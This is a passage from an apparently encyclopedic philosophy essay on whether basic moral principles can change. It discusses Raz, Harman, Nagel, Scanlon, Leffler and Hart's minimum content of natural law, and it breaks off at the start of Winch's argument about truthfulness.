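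Raz thinks that both sides can be right in a case like this. Neither has missed a hidden fact about friendship, because the practice sets the standard and is itself vague. He compares such accounts to two pianists' interpretations of a Schubert sonata, which can differ greatly without either being better. He still thinks there are limits, since a pianist can get the sonata plainly wrong, and we know that Tolstoy is a better novelist than Elizabeth Gaskell.

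The standard can then change in two ways. People may come to like a variation on it, which spreads until it becomes the new standard. Or one of several equally good interpretations may win out. If the plain speakers in the town prevail, a man who keeps quiet about a dull novel may let his friend down, even though his grandfather could have kept quiet without doing so. Raz says that such changes can happen without anyone noticing. Deliberate revolutions rarely produce the values their leaders had in mind, because a new form of the good takes definite shape only after many repeated actions and interactions.

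The older standard need not become false. Raz thinks we usually judge a thing as a member of a kind. We can admire one church as a good Byzantine church and another as a good Gothic one, even though the features that make the first good would spoil the second. Similarly, we can call the grandfather a good friend of the older kind.

What friends owe each other does seem to have changed in this town. But an older principle might explain the change, for example that people should not let down friends who reasonably rely on them. Raz's account of how standards drift does not rule this out. He also limits the discussion to what he calls cultural values, which people can generally realise only if they have some idea of what they are pursuing.

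### Values that need no practice

Morality is mostly not like opera, and Raz exempts four classes of value from the special thesis:

1. the value of pure sensations and perceptions, such as the pleasure of warm sun on one's skin;
2. the beauty of natural things, such as sunsets, although people may need a culture to appreciate it;
3. many values whose point is to make other values possible, such as freedom;
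4. the value of people, and of any other beings that can appreciate value.

Conducting an opera well requires knowing something about opera, but a shepherd can be free without any social practice existing first, even if neither he nor anyone else has ever thought about freedom.

Many moral values belong to the third or fourth class. Justice belongs to the third if it means the condition of not being treated unjustly. But treating each other justly is also part of certain relationships, and those do depend on social practices. Raz says we think of the exempt values as atemporal or eternal.

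He still thinks that moral values depend on social practices for their *point*. People with no crafts, games, arts or friendships might be free and yet have very little to do with their freedom. The invention of opera gives freedom more of a point. It also makes a new wrong possible, because a government that closes the opera houses takes away something that no government could have in 1500. But the duty not to close them derives from a principle that may have held all along, that governments should not remove valuable options without a good reason. Before there were any valuable options, this principle would have been true but useless, like a rule against theft in Hume's world of plenty.

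The lectures therefore give less support than one might expect to the idea that basic moral principles can change. If murder is wrong because people have value, nothing in the lectures suggests that it became wrong at some point. The best candidates for new principles are those that belong to particular relationships. For example, the principle that friends should keep each other's secrets may have begun to hold when friends began to confide in one another.

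But this would be a basic change only if two further things were true. First, the new form of excellence would have to bring a duty with it. A standard of success isn't enough, because a composer who writes a bad opera doesn't normally wrong anyone. Second, there must be no older principle that explains the duty. Raz's own view suggests one, since he says the appropriate response to something of value is to respect it and engage with it. An opponent of basic change can say that people should always have respected whatever was valuable, and that each new value gives them one more thing to respect. A new kind of friendship would then alter our duties much as a new flood fund does.

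Raz could reply that "respect what is valuable" is too general to explain what friends owe each other. Perhaps we understand the new duty only by comparing it with older ones, as Raz's later defence of explanation by analogy would suggest. This reply is reasonable, but it means that the social dependence of value cannot establish basic change without the argument about analogy.

### Three kinds of relativism

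Raz (1994) had already discussed these subjects together in *Moral change and social relativism*, published before the lectures in a journal issue on cultural pluralism to which Harman also contributed. In the lectures, he wants to keep social dependence while rejecting relativism, and he distinguishes several views called relativism.

Local relativism is the idea that in Rome one should do as the Romans do. A guest in a home where people take off their shoes should take off his own, because of a principle that applies to guests everywhere. Raz calls the view thoroughgoing local relativism when it covers every action, so that local practice always helps to determine what people should do. Even this view relies on at least one principle that does not depend on local practice, namely the principle that makes local practices count. Radical relativism rejects any such principle and holds that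 every standard of value depends on social conditions, for instance that standards are valid only where people practise them.

| View | What social practices determine | What holds for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Local relativism** | What people should do in some matters, such as whether to take off their shoes | The principles that make local practices count, and perhaps many others |
| **Thoroughgoing local relativism** | What people should do in every matter | At least the principle that makes local practices count |
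| **Radical relativism** | Which standards are valid at all | No standard |
| **Raz's social dependence** | Whether certain values come into being | Any value, once it exists |

Radical relativists claim that every standard must be relative. If this claim holds for everyone, at least one standard is not relative, so the claim is false. If it is true only in some societies, then it isn't true that every standard must be relative. Radical relativists can avoid the contradiction by saying that all truth is truth from some perspective, but Raz considers this a last resort because it changes the meaning of much of what we think. For example, people who condemn slavery usually mean that it is wrong, not that it is wrong from their perspective.

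Harman's normative relativism is more cautious, because his four-clause formula allows that some moral demands may apply to everyone. Harman considers the objection that the fourth clause can never be true, because a more basic demand on both people must always explain why their duties differ. He imagines an existentialist who thinks people are bound only by principles they accept. On this view, if Clara accepts a principle against lying and Ben does not, only Clara has a duty not to lie. Both then seem subject to a further demand to live by the principles they accept, which explains why their duties differ.

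Harman believes that normative relativism survives this objection and is true. One way to defend it is to argue that some general truths about duties are not themselves moral demands. "People who owe nothing have no debts to pay" is true of everyone, but it doesn't require anyone to do anything. Similarly, the existentialist might be describing which demands people face without adding another. But we would still want to know why accepting a principle makes it binding. If the answer is that people ought not to be hypocrites, the existentialist has added a moral demand after all.

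Unlike Harman, Raz doesn't have to accept that contemporaries in different societies live under different basic standards. On his view, new values can come into being, but once a value exists, it bears on everyone, whether or not their society accepts it. It might not have held for someone who lived before it existed.

### The samurai's sword

Medieval samurai reportedly had a custom of testing a sword before battle by seeing whether it could cut through a passer-by with one blow. *Styles of Moral Relativism*, a history of relativist thought, discusses several philosophers who reject the view that this was permissible for a samurai, although it would be wrong for us. Mary Midgley and Michele Moody-Adams point out that this view assumes people generally approved of the custom, even those who might be its next victims. Neil Levy concludes that relativism favors the strong over the weak, because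 it lets the samurai decide what counts as morality for everybody. Similarly, few people would say that extortion is permissible in "mafia culture", because that would imply that the shopkeepers who pay the mafia share its morality.

The victims' lack of consent is not quite enough to refute the relativist. A burglar may go to prison without consenting to it, yet agree on reflection that burglars should be imprisoned. Relativists can also say that a society's morality is what its members generally endorse, not what its strongest members can get away with. If most people in medieval Japan hated the custom, as seems likely, the relativist can condemn it too.

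But suppose the samurai were so powerful that nobody had ever learned to think of these killings as murder. A relativist who judges by general endorsement then seems to have no grounds for condemning the killings. *Styles of Moral Relativism* grants that warriors this powerful could make the killings *count* as acceptable in their time, but denies that the killings would therefore be acceptable.

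If opinion in Japan later turned against the custom, relativists may also find it hard to call the change progress, because it would seem an improvement only by the newer standard. *Friends with the Good* (2024) argues that we can rationally call such a change progress if we regard the earlier moral claims as simply false and remain open to changing our own minds, and that relativists can do both.

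The samurai example doesn't count against Raz. The warriors may have believed that testing their swords on strangers was worthwhile, but this belief doesn't create a value, and the strangers' own value doesn't depend on any practice.

Powerful people can still influence which values come into being, as well as which ones people notice. Suppose a court develops a fine tradition of poetry, while its taxes leave the farmers too exhausted to develop any arts of their own. On Raz's view, the excellence of the court's poetry exists, but the forms of excellence that the farmers might have created do not. This doesn't make the taxes just or the farmers less valuable than the poets.

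### King Arthur and liberal values

Christine Korsgaard and Robert Pippin also commented on Raz's lectures. Pippin thought that if reason cannot settle a dispute about values, the dispute is essentially a struggle for power. According to Domazet, Raz agreed that political philosophy cannot resolve deep social divisions. That is a modest concession, because a philosopher's inability to end a dispute does not show that neither side is right.

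Williams raised a harder problem about political values. Suppose most liberal values came into being in the eighteenth century. If they bear on everything, they bear on medieval kingdoms, and Williams asks what was wrong with the pre-modern world that its people did not recognise them.

One could answer that medieval people didn't overlook these values, because the values did not exist yet. We can say that a twelfth-century kingdom lacked opera without criticising anyone who lived there. But this answer is less satisfying for political values. If a king imprisoned someone for criticising him, we may want to say that he wronged his critic at the time, and a standard that began six centuries later does not seem to explain how he wronged him.

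Domazet reports that Raz responded that liberal values do not bear on everything. Raz said that they belong to particular kinds of political society, and that it makes no sense to debate liberalism with King Arthur. This reply relies on his idea that we evaluate things as members of a kind, which Domazet thinks brings him close to the Aristotelian view that Williams had criticised in Korsgaard's comment. Domazet concludes that Raz and Williams are both, in effect, unashamed relativists about political values.

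This conclusion seems hasty. The standards for a good sonnet don't apply to novels, but they remain valid in a society where nobody likes sonnets. Liberal values might likewise apply only to certain kinds of state, and a modern dictator could not escape them by persuading his subjects to despise liberalism.

However, Raz's reply makes liberal values a weaker example of values that begin. Suppose the conditional principle that if there is a modern state, it should let its critics speak has always held. This principle does not apply to Arthur, so we would judge him the same way under it as under a value that began in the eighteenth century. Thomas Nagel discusses dated moral truths, which depend on what people are able to grasp, and these might excuse Arthur for another reason.

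### Principles made by judges

Law provides a clearer example of basic principles that can begin and fade. Berman argues that social practices directly create a legal system's fundamental principles. A principle becomes part of the law when judges and other officials "take it up" by invoking it and relying on it in their decisions. A single mention by one judge is unlikely to be enough, but officials don't have to reach a consensus.

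For example, American courts have relied both on the principle that the law should be blind to race and on the principle that it should not keep racial groups subordinate. These principles often conflict in cases about preferences for minorities. Berman thinks both may be genuine principles of American law, even if neither has ever had the support of a large majority of judges.

The principles also get their weight from practice. If the courts reliably favoured colour-blindness when the two principles conflicted and other considerations were evenly balanced, colour-blindness would be the weightier principle for as long as the pattern lasted. How much a principle matters in a particular case also depends on the facts. Suppose one principle of a legal system is that long-standing practice counts in favour of an action's legality. It will support something officials have done for 200 years more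 strongly than something they have done for 20, though its general weight is the same in both cases. Berman compares the way principles combine to the addition of forces, with the stronger side determining what the law is.

If he is right, a fundamental legal principle can begin to hold because officials have taken it up, without an older legal principle to explain why. A system of norms can therefore change intelligibly at its most basic level. Berman gives practice a larger role than Raz does, because he thinks practice is enough to create a principle, and that a principle can lose its weight when the practice changes. The excellence of Greek tragedy, by contrast, does not fade when people stop performing the plays.

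But Berman considers law only "thinly normative", like the social norms in Mali, so its principles can exist without anyone having a real duty to follow them. A judge in a wicked regime could correctly report that racial supremacy was a principle of its law and still have a duty not to apply it. A true moral principle must bind people in more than this thin sense. *Foundations for Moral Relativism* raises a similar difficulty for relativists, who must show that local moral customs have real authority over people. Otherwise they have shown only that there is no universal morality, which nihilists also believe.

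Suppose someone asks why she should keep her friends' secrets. Raz could answer that friendship is good and that friends who cannot trust each other lose much of what makes it good. This is a better answer than telling her that people around here keep their friends' secrets, because it gives her a reason that doesn't depend on local approval. But to show that a basic moral principle had come into being, he would also have to show that the reason was new and did not come from an older principle about trust.

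## Can a moral truth begin when people become able to grasp it?

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that some moral reasons really are new, because people have a reason only if they are able to recognise it. He set out the idea briefly in Stepanians and Frauchiger's *Reason, Justification, and Contractualism* (2021), a collection on the work of T. M. Scanlon, and Scanlon replied to him there. The full version is the second essay in Nagel's *Moral Feelings, Moral Reality, and Moral Progress*, which came out in 2023. The argument goes roughly like this:

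1. A moral claim is true only if people have reason to act as it prescribes.
2. People have a reason only if it is accessible to them, meaning that they could grasp it with the concepts and experience open to them.
3. Historical developments have made some reasons accessible that nobody could have grasped before.
4. So some moral claims are true now but were not true in the past.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which requires only that people be able to grasp the reason, not that anyone has grasped it. A man whose priest has taught him that unbelievers deserve no mercy may never notice that he has reason to spare them, but he can see them suffer, and that is enough to make him able to grasp the reason.

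Nagel contrasts moral truths with the truth that salt is sodium chloride. Nobody in 400 BC could have understood this, because nobody had the idea of a chemical element, but it was already true and would have been true if humans had never existed. Nagel says that mathematical truths also hold whether or not anyone has reason to believe them. But a moral reason is a reason for somebody to do something. According to Ladwig's *Die wandelbare Wahrheit der Moral* (2025), Nagel thinks that severe pain was already bad in the age of the dinosaurs, though nobody had a reason to relieve it, because no creature alive could act for moral reasons. This is easy to accept, but premise 2 is the stronger claim that even a creature who can act for moral reasons does not have those it cannot grasp.

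Nagel still calls himself a realist, because he thinks that moral claims can be true or false whatever anyone believes. According to O'Grady's *Moral Feelings, Moral Reality, & Moral Progress and Analytic Philosophy & Human Life* (2024), Nagel calls his position "person-dependent realism". He thinks that if people could see that a practice is cruel, they have a reason to stop it even if they all approve of it, whereas a relativist would say that a society's acceptance of a practice can make it right. He expects future generations to find that we too were dishonest or pig-headed in ignoring truths we could have recognised.

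### Slavery and free speech

Nagel thinks that slavery was always wrong and that the ancient Greeks could have known it. Cottingham, in *Thomas Nagel, Moral Feelings, Moral Reality, and Moral Progress*, quotes him as finding it hard to believe that they could not have sensed "something sickening about slavery". O'Grady reports that Nagel also takes the opposite view seriously. The Greeks regarded slavery as necessary, and as bad luck for the slaves, so perhaps we are projecting a modern idea of humanity into the past when we call it timelessly wrong. But he suggests that Aristotle may have felt the need to defend slavery because he dimly saw that something was wrong with it.

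He takes the same view of the suppression of homosexuality. It always damaged people's freedom and happiness, and the fact that sex can produce children never justified it. Anyone could in principle have seen this, so when opinion changed in most Western countries, people gave up a belief that had been false all along.

Nagel's main example on the other side is a principle about free speech that Scanlon proposed in 1972 and named after John Stuart Mill. Suppose someone publishes a pamphlet arguing that a tax is unjust, and some readers stop paying. Under the Millian Principle, the government can't justify banning the pamphlet by pointing to the lost revenue, if revenue fell only because the pamphlet convinced people that refusing to pay was worthwhile. It also can't appeal to the harm people suffer simply by coming to believe something false. Scanlon gave up the principle a few years later,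 but Nagel still finds it plausible.

Scanlon derived the Millian Principle from the view that a government is legitimate only if its citizens can recognise its authority while regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. Someone who believed that kings rule by divine right might complain that a ban on speech was foolish or rested on a mistake, but not that its justification was one such citizens could never accept, because he had no idea that governments needed their acceptance. Nagel thinks that even Thomas More, for all his intelligence, could not have reached this idea in the England of Henry VIII, because people get it partly from living under institutions that claim such secular authority. More could have realised that he wasn't certain enough of his religion to send heretics to the stake, so he had a reason he could grasp not to do it. But he could not have grasped the Millian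 Principle, and so, according to Nagel, it did not apply to him.

Universal human rights are a similar case. In Setiya's account of the example in *Reflections of a Moral Realist* (2023), people could hardly have formed the idea of rights that hold beyond the borders of any state before there was a global system of states. Nagel holds that the claim that everyone has such rights became true when people could make sense of it.

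### Who could have known?

Nagel sorts these cases by asking whether people at the time could have recognised the reason if they had thought honestly about what they saw. An Athenian could watch a slave being whipped and imagine himself in the slave's place. Nagel adds that when a great injustice was wrong all along, the reasons against it are usually not subtle, and some people besides the victims have typically seen them long before everyone else.

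This test is hard to apply. Ladwig asks how Nagel knows what people of a given period could have understood. That nobody had a thought is poor evidence that nobody could have had it, because the first person to think it must have been able to do so a moment earlier. O'Grady points out that dissatisfied people helped to produce new political ideas by reasoning about what was wrong with the old ones, so the new ideas did not simply arrive and make new moral reasons visible.

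Nagel also says that equality of opportunity between the sexes was not even imaginable until societies reached a certain level of political, economic and educational development. In *Responses to Forst, Mantel, Nagel, Olsaretti, Parfit, and Stemplowska*, Scanlon replies that Plato imagined something very like it when he proposed choosing rulers by ability, whatever their sex. Scanlon allows that imagining this for an ideal republic is different from thinking it applies to the real offices of one's own city, which may seem to belong to men by nature. But failing to apply the idea to Athens looks more like a failure of imagination than something no Athenian could have avoided.

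Nagel's own work raises a further difficulty. In the companion essay, first published in the London Review of Books as *Types of Intuition*, he includes freedom of expression among the protections supported by "an immediate sense of what may and may not be done to people". If the sense is immediate, one might expect More to have had it. Nagel could answer that an immediate response can still depend on training, as when a fluent reader takes in a word at a glance after years of practice.

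How early a principle became accessible also depends on how precisely we state it. More could have grasped "Don't burn people for their beliefs" but not the Millian Principle, though both protect people who say things the authorities dislike. This matters because a basic change requires a new principle that does not derive from an older one. On Nagel's own account, the Millian Principle follows from a more general principle about legitimate authority, so it isn't basic. If anything basic began here, it was the principle about authority, but that might itself derive from an older requirement to treat other people as rational beings.

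### Wrong, or only excusable?

We can describe these cases more simply. Perhaps the king's censorship was wrong in 1530 for the same reasons it would be wrong now, and we should excuse him because he couldn't have known those reasons. Someone can act wrongly without deserving blame. For example, a woman who takes a stranger's identical suitcase from the airport carousel has taken what isn't hers, even if nobody could blame her for the mistake.

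Ladwig reports that Nagel calls this the "natural alternative" to his view and discusses it in a footnote. Nagel rejects it because he thinks whether something was wrong depends on what reasons people had, and that people before liberalism did not have the relevant reasons. Ladwig objects that "having" a reason is ambiguous. It can mean that the reason is accessible to a person, or only that something counts in favour of what the person might do.

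An example from Scanlon helps separate the two meanings. Suppose I need to escape through a door with a combination lock that opens if I turn the dial to 6, then 23, then 17. That fact counts in favour of turning the dial that way. But I don't know the combination, so in another sense I have no more reason to try those numbers than any others. If censorship is like this, there was a reason against it in 1530, but the king was in no position to know what it was.

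Ladwig thinks religious freedom fits this description, because nobody can prove a religious doctrine and no church has privileged access to the truth, so the reasons for spreading a religion by force were always bad. The wars of religion may have helped people see that these reasons were bad, but did not make them bad. Nagel partly agrees, since he thinks More could have recognised that his own certainty was unjustified. But Nagel denies that a general right to religious freedom, which holds whichever religion is in power, existed before anyone could make sense of it.

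Scanlon is puzzled by the idea that moral reasons could be inaccessible. It seems that we can discover that something is wrong by thinking about it in the right way, whereas we can't discover the combination of a lock or the composition of salt that way. So if a moral truth is accessible to anyone, it should be accessible to everyone. This is a problem for the simpler description as well as for Nagel's. If More needed only to think more carefully, then the truth was already within his reach, so it didn't begin later, and he can't be excused on the grounds that it was inaccessible. Both descriptions work only if some moral insights depend on experience that people can't get by reflection. That is plausible enough in private life. Many people say that they did not understand what they owed their parents until they had children, and no amount of reflection at fifteen would have taught them.

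Scanlon also shows how easily such a case can turn into an ordinary one. A Russian nobleman in the early nineteenth century would have been foolish simply to free his serfs, because they might have had no work and no way to live outside the system. But serfdom was already unjust, and the circumstances only limited what this injustice gave him reason to do.

Setiya asks what difference it makes whether a moral truth began at some point or was there all along but people had an excuse for missing it. Those people are not to blame on either view. They would also have acted the same way whichever view is true, since nobody can act on a reason they are unable to grasp.

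The choice between the simpler description and Nagel's view affects what we say about the victims. Suppose the king's officers imprison a printer in 1530 because his pamphlet has persuaded people to resent a tax. On the simpler description, they wrong him by preventing his neighbours from judging the tax for themselves, although they can't be expected to know it. On Nagel's view, he has no complaint of that kind, though they may wrong him in other ways, such as by keeping him in a freezing cell. Those of us who think the printer had the same complaint as a printer in his position would have today will prefer the simpler description.

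If moral truths can hold before anyone is able to grasp them, we may ourselves be doing terrible wrongs that no amount of honest reflection would reveal. Nagel's view rules this out. He recommends humility about our present convictions, but only because we may be failing to recognise truths already accessible to us.

### Kant at the court of King Arthur

Nagel presents the view partly as a concession to Bernard Williams, who had criticised him and others for treating political liberalism as universal. Their disagreement was an old one, and Thomas (2024) refers back to Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) and Williams's 1973 critique of utilitarianism. In a review of an earlier book of Nagel's, Williams asked whether he had to think of himself as "visiting in judgment all the reaches of history". We can imagine being Kant at the court of King Arthur and disapproving of its injustices, but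 Williams doubted that this would much influence our ethical thought. He added that a liberal who travelled back in time would have to bring the historical experience that had made him a liberal, and that this experience would not belong to the place he was visiting.

Nagel concedes that reason without experience would not have led Arthur's knights to liberalism, and he thinks this is why some liberal principles did not apply to them. But he rejects what Williams called the "relativism of distance", roughly the view that there is little point in calling a society right or wrong when its way of life is too remote to be a real option for us. Ancient Athens is as remote as Camelot, but Nagel is willing to say that its citizens had reason to free their slaves.

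Williams and Nagel also disagreed about what a reason is. Williams held that a person's reasons must connect with motives the person already has, and that those motives could have been different. If a slave owner wants only money and status, and clear thinking that starts from what he cares about would never move him to free his slaves, Williams would say that he has no reason to free them, though we may still call him cruel. Nagel would say that he has a reason if he can understand what he is doing to them. Both make a person's reasons depend on something about that person, but for Nagel it is what the slave owner can understand rather than what he wants. If Williams is right, some slave owners might have had no reason to oppose slavery, and Nagel could not treat its wrongness as a truth that bound all of them.

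Cottingham thinks Williams's picture is mistaken but at least consistent, whereas Nagel wants objective moral truths without giving them a foundation. Nagel does not base them on God or on a separate realm of moral facts like Plato's. When asked what makes them true, he says that nothing does and that they are "just true in themselves", an answer Cottingham finds too abrupt.

A defender of Nagel could reply that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that those who believe in unchanging principles usually end up saying something similar. But this reply is weaker for Nagel than for them. It is natural to suppose that a principle has always been true if nothing makes it true, but if it became true in the eighteenth century, we want to know what happened. Nagel can say that people became able to grasp it, but this explains only why the principle did not apply to them earlier. People also became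 able to grasp the idea that some races are born to rule others, without that idea becoming true.

### Progress without an earlier mistake

A society that gives up a bad practice may have learned something that was already true. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Progress in Dark Times*, the philosopher Markus Gabriel defines moral progress as becoming better at recognising what we should and shouldn't do. Nagel thinks that people did recognise an existing truth when they rejected slavery, but that other advances are different. In those cases, people compare the options open to them and ask where they should go from here. If there is reason to adopt a new principle, adopting it is progress, whether or not it would have been right for their ancestors.

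This is less odd than it sounds, because people can gain knowledge without correcting an old error. When a town replaces its wells with piped water, it makes progress, although its founders weren't wrong to dig wells. The townspeople also learn where the pipes run, which nobody could have known before there were pipes. The example shows only that this kind of learning is possible, not that moral truths are like pipes.

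The philosopher Michael Huemer uses moral progress to argue for realism. According to Leffler's *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress* (2023), Huemer believes that humanity has begun to converge on a broadly liberal morality because moral truths that are independent of anyone's mind have become better known. On this view, when many societies give up slavery and cruel punishments and extend rights to women, the most likely explanation is that they are all getting closer to the same truth.

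The dialogue *Contra Huemer On Morals* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) raises a good objection to this use of history. Western countries have given up colonies over the past fifty years or so, but they spent roughly the five centuries before that acquiring them. If Huemer had been writing in 1750, he would have concluded from the trend that morality favoured colonisation. He could reply that colonisers mostly wanted wealth and power, so the trend is weak evidence of their moral beliefs. But then he needs a way to tell which trends reflect moral insight, other than picking the ones that lead to liberalism.

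Leffler uses moral progress against realists of Huemer's kind. He assumes that some progress has taken place and aims his argument at non-naturalism, here the view that moral truths are independent of our minds, have no causal effects, and become known to us through rational intuition. He calls the argument a "contingentist challenge":

1. Contingent influences, such as culture, emotion and bias, have shaped our moral attitudes to a significant extent.
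2. Either these influences are related to the moral facts, as non-naturalists conceive of them, or they are not.
3. If they are not, they have almost certainly led us away from the facts.
4. If they are, they tend to give us knowledge of the facts, but no good explanation of moral progress is likely to work this way.
5. So we do not know the moral facts that non-naturalists believe in.
6. If we do not know them, non-naturalism is false.

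Leffler defends premise 4 by arguing that explanations are worse than their more scientific rivals when they appeal to facts that have no effects and to a special power of intuition. A historian can explain the abolition of slavery by citing slave revolts, religious movements and economic changes, and it isn't clear what we would add by saying that people also intuited a moral fact.

Premise 1 is more controversial than it looks, because Leffler counts an influence as contingent only if it doesn't reliably connect our attitudes with the moral truth. He counts rational reflection as contingent, since people often reason from aims that have nothing to do with morality, or make a false theory more consistent by giving up a true belief. Huemer would agree that reflection can go wrong in these ways, but he thinks it has tended to go right over centuries. Leffler recognises that Premise 6 is also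 open to doubt, because there could be moral truths that nobody knows.

The challenge does not apply to other kinds of realism. Some realists think that moral facts have effects, so people may have abolished slavery partly because it was bad. Others think that moral facts depend on our responses, in which case it is not surprising that we can know them.

Nagel seems closer to Leffler's target, since he believes in moral truths that we can't reduce to facts of any other kind. But while Huemer thinks the experience of living under a modern state could at most help people see a truth that already held, Nagel thinks it is part of what allows the truth to apply to them. His view therefore connects the historical influences to the moral facts. This doesn't fully answer Leffler, because the same experience made both liberalism and fascism thinkable, and Nagel still has to explain why we should trust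 the process that led us to one rather than the other.

Even if convergence is good evidence for realism, we can't use it to determine whether moral truths have a beginning. If several surveyors independently agree about where a town's pipes run, the pipes are probably there, but we can't infer from their agreement when the pipes were laid. Similarly, we should expect people to start agreeing about the truth about free speech only after they can grasp it, whether that truth is timeless or began when they became able to grasp it.

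### Is accessibility itself a fixed principle?

Nagel's second premise, that people have only the reasons they are able to recognise, seems never to change. If it is true, it was presumably true in ancient Athens, and it would be strange if it had become true in 1700. Someone who denies that basic moral principles change may say that this premise is the unchanging principle behind all of Nagel's new truths.

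But the premise doesn't require anyone to do anything. It is more like the claim that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, which many philosophers take to be a truth about what duties are, not a further duty. A fixed truth about the nature of reasons is compatible with change in the most basic moral principles, just as a country can change its capital without changing the definition of "capital city".

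It is hard to explain why a reason has to be accessible. A natural answer is that it would be unfair to hold people to standards they had no way of knowing. But that is itself a moral principle, and it seems always to have held. It is also a principle about blame, so it gives us grounds for excusing More but not for denying that he did anything wrong. Nagel needs a different answer, perhaps that a reason must be able to guide the person who has it. But the combination of the lock can't guide me if I don't know it, and it still counts in favour of turning the dial to 6.

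Opponents can also argue that it was already true five hundred years ago that if a society ever came to resemble ours, it ought to accept the Millian Principle. Nagel says that this was true only trivially, just as, if a sea battle takes place on Tuesday, it was already true on Sunday that there would be one. The truth on Sunday doesn't explain the battle. Similarly, he thinks the old conditional was true because of the reasons people have now, and doesn't explain those reasons.

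O'Grady turns Nagel's comparison with the sea battle against him. She suggests that, by the same logic, we can correctly say that people in the distant past had moral reasons not to be cruel, even though they couldn't recognise them. This doesn't quite follow, because nobody was fighting at sea on Sunday, and a truth about later people does not by itself give earlier people a reason. A better objection is that Nagel hasn't explained why the reasons are new. Scanlon's old argument is that censorship is wrong because it deprives citizens of the grounds for deciding for themselves whether to obey the law. It did that to the subjects of Henry VIII as well. Nagel says that they could not have understood the objection even if someone had described our circumstances to them in detail. He may be right, but this shows that the reason was hidden from them. It doesn't settle whether a hidden reason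 can still count, which is what he and Ladwig disagree about.

Premise 2 also implies that a moral truth could end. Suppose a dictator burns every library and has children taught that the ruler is a fact of nature who doesn't need their agreement. After three generations, nobody has the idea that a government should answer to the people it governs. The dictator certainly acted wrongly, since he knew what he was destroying. But if the idea is now as inaccessible as it was to More, then on Nagel's view the dictator's great-grandson has no reason of this kind to let people speak. Nagel might reply that the idea is still accessible, because the subjects could eventually work it out again. But he says that a route to a reason must be open to people at the time, not just after centuries of further history. If he relaxed this requirement for the dictator's subjects, he would have to relax it for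 More too.

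## Are some principles fixed because every human society needs them?

Nagel's examples of new moral truths depend on a history that many societies never had. But people everywhere can be hurt, and every society has to find food and bring up children. If some moral principles depend only on permanent conditions like these, they might never change, even though they depend on how human beings live. Similarly, our need for vitamin C depends on how our bodies work, but it has held in every century so far.

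### Hart's five facts

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a well-known case that every human society needs certain principles in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He assumes only that people generally want to go on living. He admits that this might have been otherwise, but points out that anyone who asks how people should live together already assumes that they aim to live. Older theorists of natural law thought that human beings had a proper end, just as an acorn's end is to become an oak, but they disagreed about what it was. Aristotle included the cultivation of the intellect, and Aquinas the knowledge of God.

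Hart lists five obvious facts and argues that each gives people who want to survive a reason to have certain rules. He calls these rules the "minimum content of Natural Law".

| Fact | What it gives people reason to have | When the reason would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerability:** people can injure and kill one another, and are sometimes inclined to | Rules that restrict violence | If people had shells that made them almost immune to attack |
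| **Approximate equality:** nobody can dominate others alone for long, since even the strongest must sleep | A system of mutual restraint and compromise | If a few people were immensely strong and hardly needed rest |
| **Limited altruism:** people care about others, but not reliably | Rules that require restraint | If people were angels, who would not need the rules, or devils, who would not keep them |
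| **Limited resources:** food, clothes and shelter are scarce and take work | Some form of property and, once people divide up the work, rules about exchange and promises | If people could draw their food from the air, as plants do |
| **Limited understanding and strength of will:** some people will grab a short-term gain | Organized punishment of those who break the rules | In very small, close-knit groups |

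The fourth fact is close to Hume's point about scarcity and justice. Hart adds an account of how such facts are connected with rules. Suppose psychologists discovered that a society can maintain a moral code only if parents feed their infants in a certain way. The feeding would help cause the code, but it would not be anybody's reason for having one. Vulnerability, by contrast, gives people a reason to have a moral code that they can see for themselves.

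Hart also thinks that statements such as "every society needs rules against violence" belong in a category of their own. This one is true for as long as human beings and their world keep their main features. It differs both from statements that are true by definition and from ordinary facts about societies, such as the fact that many of them brew beer.

If people need a rule because of certain features of human life, the rule is permanent only if those features are. Such a rule also doesn't seem basic, because it seems to rest on those features together with a further principle, perhaps that people ought to maintain the rules they need in order to live together. If the features changed, the rule could lapse, but the further principle would still hold.

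### If people could not be injured

Hart says that if people lost their vulnerability to one another, an obvious reason for "Thou shalt not kill" would vanish. In such a world, knives, poison and hammer blows would do no harm, but people would still need food, grow old and die. We can work out what else would vanish along with that reason.

If people could not be injured, rules against stabbing and poisoning would lose their point. But people could still kill a man by locking him in a cellar without food, so a rule against killing would still have a purpose. They could also carry off a neighbour or touch her against her will. She would not be injured, but she could object, as she could today, that it is her body and she didn't agree. Our vulnerability to injury is therefore not the only reason for rules against assault.

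Property and promises would matter as much as ever. A farmer might starve if someone stole her grain, and there would be no bread if the miller broke his promise to grind the grain. Punishment would have to change, since nobody could flog or hang a thief, but fines and prison would still work.

Less obviously, the second fact on the list, rough equality, would be less certain. Even the strongest man has to sleep, but a sleeping tyrant has less to fear from neighbours who can't hurt him. They could still tie him up, so rough equality might survive. The tyrant couldn't threaten to hurt them either, so he would have to control them through their food, which would make the rules about property more important than they are now.

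If people became invulnerable for a year, the principle that they should not injure one another would presumably still be true, but it would have nothing to forbid, like the rule against theft in a world of plenty. When people became vulnerable again, we wouldn't need a new principle to explain why stabbing was wrong again. Society's need for the principle therefore doesn't explain its permanence, because the principle would hold even during the year when no society needed it.

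### Whom the rules must protect

The rules a society needs also fall well short of a principle against murder. Hart says that a society can survive if it protects only some of its members. Slave owners may be very sensitive to one another's claims and hardly notice that their slaves are human. He cites a passage in *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck says that a steamboat explosion hurt nobody, though it killed a black man, and Aunt Sally replies that this was lucky, because sometimes people do get hurt. If a fixed principle must be one that every society needs, it may require only that enough people refrain from killing one another to keep the rest under control.

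This is a problem for anyone who uses Hart's list to show which moral principles are true, though not for Hart, who was asking what a society's law and accepted morality must contain. Suppose a traveller kills a hermit for his blanket, and nobody ever finds out or misses the hermit. The killing makes no society less likely to survive, but it is wrong because of what it does to the hermit, who can be hurt and wants to live. So if human conditions explain why murder has always been wrong, the relevant condition is probably that each person is vulnerable, whether or not their society needs a rule to protect them. This explanation makes the principle just as lasting, and it also covers slaves.

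### Truthfulness in any society with a language

Peter Winch's essay "Nature and Convention" (1960) tries to show that one norm is inescapable for a different reason. According to Hertzberg, in *Philosophy as the Art of Disagreement*, the essay discusses Karl Popper's dualism of facts and decisions. If norms belong on the side of decisions, people could presumably have decided on others. Winch thought that this could not be true of truthfulness. His argument goes roughly like this:

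1. Every human society has a language.
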